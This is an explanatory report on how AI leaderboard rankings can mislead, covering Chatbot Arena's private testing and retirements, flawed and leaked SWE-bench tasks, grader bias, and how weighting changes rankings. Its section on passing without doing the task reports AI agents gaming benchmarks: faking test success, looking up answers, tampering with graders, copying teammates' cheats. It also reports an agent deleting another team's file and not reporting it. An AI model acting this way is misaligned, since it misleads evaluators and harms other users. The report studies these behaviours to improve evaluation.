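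"The Leaderboard Illusion", an audit of Chatbot Arena, estimates that proprietary models received 61.4% of Arena's data. Arena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8% when the true share was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The audit separates models with fully open licences, at 8.9%, from those such as Llama that anyone can download under a more restrictive licence, at 29.7%. Together they make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. The gap between proprietary models and those with restrictive licences is also smaller per model than in total. The audit included about 120 proprietary models, which received around 0.5% of the data each, compared with 0.36% for each of the 83 models with restrictive licences.

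Most of the 243 models on Arena had all but disappeared from battles without an announcement, but the count that Singh and colleagues give is too high. They write that Arena had "silently deprecated" 205 models, while its code listed only 47 as retired. They count a model as silently deprecated if it averaged ten or fewer battles between March 3 and April 23, 2025. But their breakdown by type of licence adds up only if the 205 includes about 38 models that Arena had listed as retired, which leaves about 167.

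Retirement was common for every type of model, affecting 80% of the proprietary ones and just under 90% of the others. The types differed more in how often Arena gave notice. It had listed 30% of the proprietary models as retired, but only 2.4% of the downloadable ones with restrictive licences.

A retired model's score is based on the prompts used while it was active, but the mix of prompts changes over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two types of task, and retired one model just before the tasks it was good at became common. The final order of the four models changed. They chose extreme win rates (one model's chance of beating the retired one fell from 90% to 20% between tasks), so the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorted Arena's. The leaders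 are usually still in battles, so the problem mostly affects comparisons with older models.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a second-place Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, one of the new models. The score belonged to an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which differed from the version people could download. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Arena then put the downloadable version to the vote, where it ranked around 32nd.

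Luck in the votes can't explain a fall of about 30 places. Voters preferred the experimental version, and more votes would have confirmed it. But a developer who chose Maverick because of its rank got a different model from the one voters had judged. The case doesn't show how much Meta gained from testing 27 versions, because nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how the other versions scored. Comparing the model's name on the leaderboard with its name on the download page would have caught the problem, since only the leaderboard name included the word "experimental".

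### What Arena has changed

Arena revised its rules within a month of the audit. The table compares LMArena's policy of May 27, 2025, with the five changes that Singh and colleagues called urgent.

| Recommendation | May 2025 policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every tested version's score, with no withdrawals | Developers receive private scores and can withdraw a version |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, but a "provisional" label after more than ten parallel tests |
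| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Retirement depends on newer versions and on cheaper, better rivals |
| Favour pairs whose order is still uncertain | Fixed weights that favour new and leading models |
| List all retired models | A public list from June 15, 2025 |

Arena thus adopted the recommendation on listing retired models and partly adopted the one on private tests. It also promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that outsiders could recompute the scores. But the votes don't show how many versions a company tried before launch or which of the anonymous ones were its own.

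The provisional label is a weak safeguard. A developer can avoid it by testing exactly ten versions, even though the best of ten identical versions with 3,000 votes each scores about 10 points too high. Models that do get the label lose it after 2,000 new votes. If Arena keeps the 3,000 earlier votes in the calculation, three fifths of the original inflation then remains in the score.

Later changes have made ranks harder to check in some ways and easier in others. In 2025 the public leaderboard included only generally available models. The April 2026 rules still allow private tests, and they also allow preliminary scores to appear before general availability, when few outsiders can check that the ranked model is the one the developer later releases. Arena now publishes rank spreads, which make it easier to see when a lead is within the noise, but they don't account for versions that the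 developer discarded.

Hays and colleagues propose a different remedy, which doesn't require a limit on entries. Each developer would have to rank its own models before the results came in. If two of them then finished in the opposite order, both would get the lower of the two scores. A lucky score for an extra copy would therefore gain nothing unless the developer had predicted which copy would get it. In simulations based on Arena data, the method made the overall ranking more accurate even when developers misranked some of their own models.

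### Questions to ask of a vote-based rank

- Is the ranked model the one on sale? Compare the full name on the leaderboard, including any date or word such as "experimental" or "preview", with the name in the vendor's documentation. If they differ, the rank belongs to another model until the vendor shows otherwise.

- How many versions did the developer test, and what happened to the rest? Only the developer and the leaderboard's operator know, so a buyer has to ask. Without an answer, it is still possible to work out how many hidden tries a lead could survive. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimate that 27 related versions are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on how alike they are. For two models with 3,000 votes each, an ordinary one-sided test requires a lead of about 15 points. Five independent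 tries raise this to about 21, and 19 tries to about 25.

- Was the lead clear in the first place? On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used tests rather than votes, Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that a model was better than the one directly below it. All but three lacked statistical support even if nobody had tested any hidden versions. It makes little sense to worry about hidden selection when a lead is already too small to count.

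- How many of the votes came in after the release? A score that drops by 10 or 15 points in the first weeks probably owed something to luck. If it holds up through thousands of new votes, voters do like the model, whatever the developer did beforehand.

- Are both models still in battles? If one has retired, its score reflects older prompts and perhaps older opponents, and a small gap between the two means little.

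- Could a few votes have decided it? *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing a very small number of votes could change the leaders on Arena and on several other voting sites. It also cites work in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top ranks. LMArena's 2025 policy lists defences such as bot detection and a daily limit on votes from each internet address. Where an operator publishes its votes, an outsider can remove small batches and see whether the order holds.

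## How to check the test behind a score

A score on a fixed test depends on the questions and the grader, and a fault in either can go unnoticed for years. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that OpenAI released in August 2024. It became the standard coding benchmark, but eighteen months after its release OpenAI advised other developers to stop reporting scores on it.

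### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, turns past repairs to open-source software into test questions. Each task starts from an "issue", a bug report or request that the project's developers have since dealt with. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and must write a change to the code, called a patch. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the model can't see. The first group fails on the old code and passes after the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and after the fix, so it shows whether the patch has broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its patch passes every test.

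The original SWE-bench had 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, with 850 from the web framework Django (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Some tests rejected correct fixes, and many issues were too vague to have one right answer. OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

Companies liked a test that used real work, needed no human graders and came with a promise that people had checked every question. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic printed the score in their release notes and that vendors put it in sales presentations. He also cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs showing that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

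### Why OpenAI retired it

Over six months, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found. The reviewers judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

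In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required some detail of the original repair that a correct patch didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The developers had named a function `get_annotation`, and the tests loaded it by name, so a working patch that used any other name failed. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for things the description didn't mention. The description of a mathematics task covered one bug, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

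The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI didn't audit. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, not far above the record at the time.

OpenAI also found that answers had leaked. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had been trained on. This is plausible for the recent gains, since 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points and the record had risen by six. It doesn't explain how models solved most of the other tasks.

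Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### The replacement

In the same post, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety also announced, in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, that it would track the new benchmark on its public dashboard. It described the benchmark's public set as 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best score on that set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

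OpenAI then audited Pro too and withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, which led to a count of 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's published estimate of about 30% lies between the two. The engineers did not review the other 445 tasks, so any faults the filter missed are still there.

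Pro had both faults that OpenAI had found in Verified's tests, and two more. Some task descriptions were misleading. In an example The Decoder cited, the description specified one space but the hidden test required two. Other tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete patch could pass, and the engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

These figures seem inconsistent with the record score. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, yet one reached 80.3%. Even if that model solved every sound task, at least 8 to 14 points of its score must have come from broken ones, depending on which count of broken tasks is right. Weak tests, lucky guesses about hidden requirements and leaked solutions could each explain some of those points. OpenAI found a few leaks in Pro, though they were rarer and milder than in Verified.

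Outsiders can't check OpenAI's count of broken tasks because, as Ganhotra complains, OpenAI didn't say which tasks it had judged broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the retraction came in the same week as the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that sells coding models has an interest in how people measure them, which is a good reason to want the label for each task, though the timing isn't evidence against the count.

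### What bad items do to a comparison

Broken tasks can be fairly harmless. If 30% of the tasks are broken in a way that makes them impossible for any model to pass, a true lead of ten points shrinks to seven and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when one model does better than another on the broken tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, of which 82 are flawed, as in OpenAI's audit of Verified. Another 100 are sound, but their solutions leaked into model A's training data and not model B's. The numbers of solved tasks below are invented, except for the 31 flawed tasks that A solves. That figure is the number of almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved.

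| Tasks | Number | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, not leaked | 318 | 270 (84.9%) | 286 (89.9%) |
| Sound, leaked to A | 100 | 97 (97.0%) | 90 (90.0%) |
| Flawed | 82 | 31 (37.8%) | 5 (6.1%) |
| All | 500 | 398 (79.6%) | 381 (76.2%) |

Model A leads by 3.4 points on the full benchmark. Removing the flawed tasks puts model B ahead by 2.2 points, and removing the leaked tasks as well widens its lead to 5.0. Neither model's lead is firm, because a gap between two scores on 318 tasks has a margin of error of about ±5 points if the models' errors are independent, and the margin on the full benchmark is about the same.

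### Looking for leaked answers

Doing this sum for a real benchmark requires knowing which items have leaked. OpenAI tried to find out by getting models to recite the answers. For each Verified task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the tests and the developers' fix, and had it question another model for 15 turns, varying its approach. A judge model rated how much detail about the task the other model revealed, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't supplied the answer itself.

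The published examples vary in strength. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's identifier, reproduced the exact change to a rule for valid usernames, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines from the astronomy package Astropy word for word, but the fix deleted those lines. They were in the old code, which any model taking the test receives, so the quotation is better evidence that Claude knew Astropy than that it knew the fix. OpenAI didn't say how many tasks had leaked. Testing whether a model can recite a solution also misses models that learned from the solution but can't repeat it.

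A researcher with access to the training data can compare a model's results on test items that closely resemble that data with its results on items that don't. Ganhotra reports that Riddell, Ni and Cohan did this in 2024 for two older coding benchmarks and found gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Few companies open their training data to outsiders, though. The gap may also overstate the effect of leaked test items, because programming exercises that appear often on the web are also likely to be easy.

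Without such access, one can still compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends. If it does much worse on the later problems, it may have memorised the earlier ones, or the later ones may just be harder. Rewording the problems is another check, but it can also be inconclusive. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) cites several studies in which models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell significantly when researchers altered the questions. A large fall suggests that a model had learned the particular questions, but a small one doesn't rule out that it saw them, since a model can learn a method from leaked solutions and apply it to a reworded problem.

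Developers run their own checks. In a footnote to its release of Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Ganhotra, Anthropic wrote that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version, but it still reported the scores.

None of these methods catches an agent that looks up the answer during the test. NIST calls this "solution contamination" and gives an example from SWE-bench Verified. To find it, someone has to read the record of what the agent did, and NIST warns that its own tool for reviewing such records can miss cases.

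### Passing without doing the task

An agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the task, because the grader checks for signs of success that can be faked. The agent may find the expected answer in a file the testers left accessible, write code that handles only the inputs in the tests, or tamper with the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. In one coding task, an agent had to patch a program so that it produced a smaller compressed file. Its patch cut the end off any file that was still too big. This ruined the file, but the patch passed because the test only compared lengths.

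*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took that example from an audit of 4,487 passing patches on five benchmarks. Its system has an AI agent list what a task's description requires and write new tests for anything a patch may have missed. The system keeps a new test only if the reference solution passes it. When a patch fails a new test, a second agent checks that the description called for the tested behaviour. This procedure rejected 34.4% of the patches, some for tricks and others for honest oversights.

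| Benchmark | Passing patches rejected | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 1,240 of the 1,545 rejected patches. The corrected scores probably understate ability, because the audit removes undeserved passes but doesn't correct undeserved failures. The audit also depends on judgments about what a vague description requires. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version that reuses each new test on every patch for the same task, but their full audit agreed with only 49% of its rejections. They mainly blame underspecified descriptions for the disagreement.

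Cheating can inflate a score more than weak tests do. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and had each run audited. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Many searched the web for published solutions. The strictest warning against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although a warning made four models cheat more often. NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of the records from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so the rate evidently varies widely with the models, the setup and the audit method.

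Asking a model whether it cheated can't replace an audit of what it did. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to read everything its test agents did in cybersecurity evaluations. All five models cheated, and AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cheating. When testers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models said less than half the time that it was wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

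Agents that share their work can also learn cheats from each other. In experiments in Vaid's (2026) *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that any work passing the visible tests would count. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. An evaluator who lets agents see earlier submissions should therefore remove the cheats from the record rather than just mark them as rejected.

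In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for individual models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. The table combines figures from the tracker and from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
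|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using, and didn't report it. Small differences in the table mean little, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between 4% and 50% is far too large to be noise. Subtracting these rates from a model's coding score would still be a mistake, because an agent's chances to cheat differ from one benchmark to the next. The rates are better used to decide which models' results most need an audit.

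### New questions, hidden questions and audit trails

The most direct remedy for leaked questions is to replace them with new ones. LiveCodeBench, for example, records the date of each programming problem, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. But each batch may be harder or easier than the last, which makes scores from different months hard to compare. New questions can also have bad tests. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks from scratch instead of adapting old code fixes. DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks this way, but the benchmark still had the second-highest rejection rate of the five that Yao and colleagues audited.

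Hidden questions are harder to leak, so Gray Swan keeps its own private. But outsiders can't inspect them. OpenAI could audit Pro's 731 tasks because they are public. If a hidden task's test required two spaces where the description specified one, it could go on failing correct answers indefinitely.

The curator of a hidden test may do business with the companies whose models it ranks. Bansal and Maini point out that Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models on a private leaderboard. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, according to Faisal, but sells private evaluations to AI developers. A curator could favour a client without meaning to. If the same people write training examples for a client and later grade its model, they may prefer answers that sound like their own.

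Bansal and Maini simulated this with two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of human graders. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers used each set of answers to train a copy of a small Mistral model. Both graders then compared the two trained models' answers to 805 new requests. Claude preferred the model trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that model 49.3% of the time. The paper reports a separate bias for each grader, 10.5% for Claude and 12.9% for GPT-4o, but both figures come from the same difference of 93 votes. The experiment shows that the choice of grader matters, but it can't show which grader was biased. It also leaves open whether human annotators would behave the same way.

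Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publish a statement of their financial interests. Some already do. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that it received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The policy follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps. For instance, it requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Its employment check also doesn't cover pending job offers. Disclosure helps a reader decide how far to trust a hidden test, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

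Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish how the benchmark was reviewed, what was removed, which unstated details its tests require, what steps were taken to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the model would get a second score on that part. In the worked example, the second score would have put B ahead. He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, such as "Expert-SWE", on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without disclosing the test's contents.

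The proposal takes little work compared with building a new benchmark. It also works with hidden questions, because a curator can publish a second score and a count of the faults without revealing any tasks. But when a company writes the audit trail for its own test, readers still have to take the company's word for it. The audit trail would be more convincing if an outside reviewer read the questions under a confidentiality agreement.

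Statistics on the scores also can't replace reading the tasks. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates 158 benchmarks by how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave and how many capable models have published scores on them. An impossible task lowers every model's score, and the index counts the lost points as room for improvement, so broken questions can make a benchmark look healthier.

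## How to decide whether one ranking answers your question

Even if every task in a benchmark is sound and nobody has cheated, a single ranking can put the wrong model first for a particular buyer, because someone has to decide how much each part of the score counts. The table shows coding and writing scores for two invented models.

| | Coding | Writing | Equal weights | 70% coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
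| Model A | 80 | 50 | 65 | 71 |
| Model B | 60 | 74 | 67 | 64.2 |

Suppose model A scores 20 points higher than model B on coding and 24 points lower on the other tasks. A leaderboard that weights the two equally puts B first, with an average of 67 to A's 65, but a company whose work is 70% coding should prefer A. If w is the share of coding, A's lead is 20w − 24(1 − w), or 44w − 24 points, so A is ahead when coding makes up more than about 55% of the work. Readers can't work this out from the two averages alone.

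### What a rank leaves out

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, describe the problem using the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a product. They treat a leaderboard as a consumer of models too, which they admit is unorthodox, so they can compare its preferences with practitioners'. A model's utility to the leaderboard depends only on its rank, while its utility to a practitioner depends on accuracy, size, speed, energy use and other qualities, which each practitioner values differently. The argument assumes only that improving one quality never makes a model less useful if everything else stays the same, and doesn't require anyone's exact utility function.

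A gain in accuracy raises a model's utility to the leaderboard only if the model overtakes another one. Suppose two simple models score 78% and 81% on a task and a large one scores 92%. A small model that scored 85% would help people who can't run the large one, but its developer would get little credit for it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that practitioners, by contrast, benefit from any gain. This is a little oversimplified, since a hospital that needs 95% accuracy may gain nothing from a rise from 85% to 90%. But the hospital's threshold depends on its work and doesn't change when a competitor releases a better model.

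Most leaderboards at the time also ignored the cost of running a model. GPT-3 set records on several tasks in 2020, but most researchers could not have reproduced a model of that size, and its developer restricted access to it. Leaderboards usually gave no credit for coping with unusual input or for working equally well for different groups of people. Developers still built more efficient models. DistilBERT was 40% smaller and 60% faster than the model it came from and kept 97% of its language understanding. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept this, but argue that developers would build more such models if leaderboards rewarded them.

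Since no ranking can suit everyone, one proposal is for leaderboards to require developers to report each model's size, training time, response delay and energy efficiency. The proposal also suggests reporting results for the group a model serves worst. Users could then filter out models that are too big or slow and set their own weights for the rest. For people with similar needs, such as game programmers, leaderboard operators could estimate suitable weights by asking what they would pay to cut the delay from 200 to 100 milliseconds. Arena's price comparison now does part of this.

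### Setting your own weights

Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, built a leaderboard of this kind. They first had to find a way to add up accuracy in percentage points, memory in gigabytes and speed in examples per second. Their solution was to estimate an exchange rate for each measure. They sort the models by accuracy, divide the difference in memory between each pair of neighbours by the difference in accuracy, ignore the sign, and average the results. If the average is 0.5 gigabytes per point, each gigabyte saved counts as two points of accuracy. The total score is

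score = Σ w_M × (M / r_M)

where M is a model's value on one measure, r_M is the exchange rate and w_M is the weight. By default, accuracy gets half the weight and the other measures share the rest equally.

The exchange rates between metrics reflect the differences between the models on the leaderboard rather than how much of one metric users would give up to improve another, and they change when new models are added. Ma and colleagues call them a starting point for users to adjust.

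Adjusting the weights in a weighted sum can have odd results, because enough speed can make up for many wrong answers. In a test of recognising whether a text is positive or negative, an old, lightweight model called FastText came last of seven under the default weights. It rose to third when Ma and colleagues moved weight to speed and memory. FastText was about four times as fast as the leading model, DeBERTa, and used a third of the memory, but it scored only 53 for accuracy against DeBERTa's 76.

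A buyer with a firm requirement is better off using a cut-off. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022), a paper on search systems, suggests setting a limit on cost or delay and ranking the systems within it by accuracy. A buyer can also set a minimum accuracy and look for the cheapest system that meets it.

### Different requests, different orders

Weights also matter on vote-based leaderboards, where they depend on what people happen to ask. Jung and colleagues sorted three months of Arena prompts from 2025 into 400 topics and 53 broader categories. They ranked the 53 models in each category and compared each ranking with the overall one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

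The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage, but only 0.70 for the visible parts of websites and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax M1 came 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. Some of the roughly 2,800 combinations of model and category would look unusual by chance, but MiniMax M1's mathematics result was more than eight standard errors from its results elsewhere.

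The overall ranking also includes many votes that are weak evidence of quality. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, and voters still picked a winner 79% of the time. On mathematics prompts with a definite answer, when two AI judges agreed that only one reply was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. When the judges agreed that both were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, perhaps because they liked one explanation better.

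Jung and colleagues' interface lets users select categories, double the weight of important ones and read the prompts behind each result. Ten people experienced with AI models used it to choose a model for a particular job, such as a tutoring chatbot. They often found topics they didn't need within a broad category and removed them. One participant ignored a model's 100% win rate because it rested on very few votes. Another, choosing a model for mathematics lessons, cared little about a weakness in comparing decimals because students could do that themselves.

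The participants had reasons for their choices, but the study didn't test whether the chosen models did the job better. Jung and colleagues also warn that users can choose categories too narrowly or build their organisation's biases into the weights.

### Different voters, different orders

People may also disagree about the same kind of answer. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 models by 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. All three authors work at Prolific, which supplied the participants. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and judged which was better overall and on four narrower qualities.

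Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, ranked first in that older group in both countries.

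Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so part of this movement is noise. But each age, political and ethnic group had between about 1,800 and 2,600 comparisons, so noise alone should have moved the ranks by similar amounts for all three. Age therefore probably matters, though the reason is less clear, because participants chose their own topics and older people may have asked about different things.

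*compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's voting site, calls the site's rankings "indicative rather than definitive" because they depend on the prompts and on who chooses to take part.

Differences between individual voters are harder to measure. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 frequent Arena voters. These rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.43 using Elo, a chess rating system that updates scores after every game, but only 0.04 using a Bradley–Terry model. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking fails most users, but their data are too sparse to show this. The average voter had submitted 59 different prompts, so each of the 20 models appeared only about six times per voter. If both methods measured personal taste accurately, their results shouldn't differ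 this much on the same votes.

Even a perfectly measured average can hide the preferences of a large minority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical groups of users who rank six models, a to f. In the divided group, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the mixed group, opinions vary more, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. For any two models, 60% of users in each group prefer the one with the earlier letter, so a Bradley–Terry model produces the same ranking for both groups, from a to f. If people try only the top three, everyone in the mixed group finds their favourite, while 40% of the divided group get the three models they like least.

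Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule to prevent this. For any k, no more than 1/k of users should prefer the same excluded model to every model in the top k. The divided group's top three break the rule because 40% of its users, more than the one third allowed, prefer f to a, b and c. A ranking that follows the rule would move f up, but building one requires several comparisons from each user.

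In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how much users lose when everyone gets the same model. They used about 115,000 Arena votes to model how much people value accuracy, length, tables and other features of an answer. They then simulated 1,000 users with different tastes choosing among ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best on average, but 53% of the simulated users had a different favourite.

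The loss from giving everyone the same model was still fairly small. Giving each user their favourite model beat giving everyone Gemini 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no gain. Choosing a model for each prompt, without knowing the user or seeing the answers, gained nothing. Telling Gemini about the user's tastes worked better, beating plain Gemini 68% of the time on a subset of 100 prompts. For ordinary chat, a user may gain more by telling the top model what they like than by looking for another one. But these results come from simulated choices among older models and leave out price and delay.

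### The case for one number

A single ranking takes seconds to read and gives researchers a common target. Even critics of leaderboards recognize their benefits. Ma and colleagues credit benchmarks with allowing direct comparisons and setting clear research goals, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky agree that leaderboards have helped produce more accurate models.

A fixed formula also makes selective reporting harder, as SPEC's did for computer makers. If vendors can choose the weights, selective reporting may return. In the example at the start of this section, B's vendor could advertise an average with 50% coding and A's vendor one with 60%, and both could truthfully rank their own model first. Buyers who set their own weights can avoid fooling themselves by doing so before they look at the scores.

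A single score also works well for showing broad progress. When new models beat old ones on nearly every test, any sensible weighting of the tests will show the improvement.

### Why varied tests give unstable rankings

The weights matter more when the tests disagree. Zhang and Hardt (2024) study this in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* using social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision. They treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate.

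The starting point is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 about methods that combine several rankings of at least three candidates into one overall ranking. A reasonable method should put A above B if every voter does, and no single voter should always get their way. The order of A and B should depend only on how voters rank those two, and the method should work for any set of rankings. Arrow proved that no method can meet all these conditions.

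Some benchmarks rank models by how often they beat one another across tasks. These rankings break the condition about A and B, so adding a new model can change the order of the existing ones. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks.

| Tasks | Order with three models | Order with model 4 added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

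Models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each before model 4 joins the ranking. Model 4 loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but to model 1 on only six, so model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16. The order of models 1, 2 and 3 on each task has not changed.

Averaging the scores avoids this problem, because adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages. But each test's influence still depends on how widely its scores are spread, as on the Artificial Analysis index. To show this, Zhang and Hardt replace part of a test's answer key with random answers. If a share α of the key stays correct and random guessing scores p, a model's score s becomes αs + (1 − α)p. This brings the scores closer together without changing their order.

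Suppose half the answers in the writing test from the first example are random and that guessing scores 25. A's writing score falls from 50 to 37.5 and B's from 74 to 49.5. With equal weights, A now leads 58.75 to 54.75, although B is still the better writer. The random answers have the same effect on the order as halving the weight of writing.

Zhang and Hardt measure how much the tasks in a benchmark disagree with

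diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

for n tasks and m models. To get S, add up each model's ranks across the tasks, subtract the average total from each model's total, square the differences and add them. If every task gives the same order, diversity is 0, and for random orders it is close to 1. The nine tasks above, with three models, score 0.96.

The researchers then searched for the changes that would disturb each ranking most, using random answers for seven benchmarks that average scores and extra models for eleven that count wins. GLUE, whose tasks are fairly similar, had a diversity of 0.16, and the worst change they found reversed the order of 11% of its model pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst change they found reversed 54%. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 among the benchmarks that average scores and 0.61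 among those that count wins.

These are worst cases, and some of the changes almost removed a task from the benchmark. But even when at least half of each test's answers stayed correct, one of the Open LLM Leaderboard's top 100 models could still move about 45 places. The ranking on a benchmark that covers very different abilities is therefore likely to depend heavily on the benchmark's weights.

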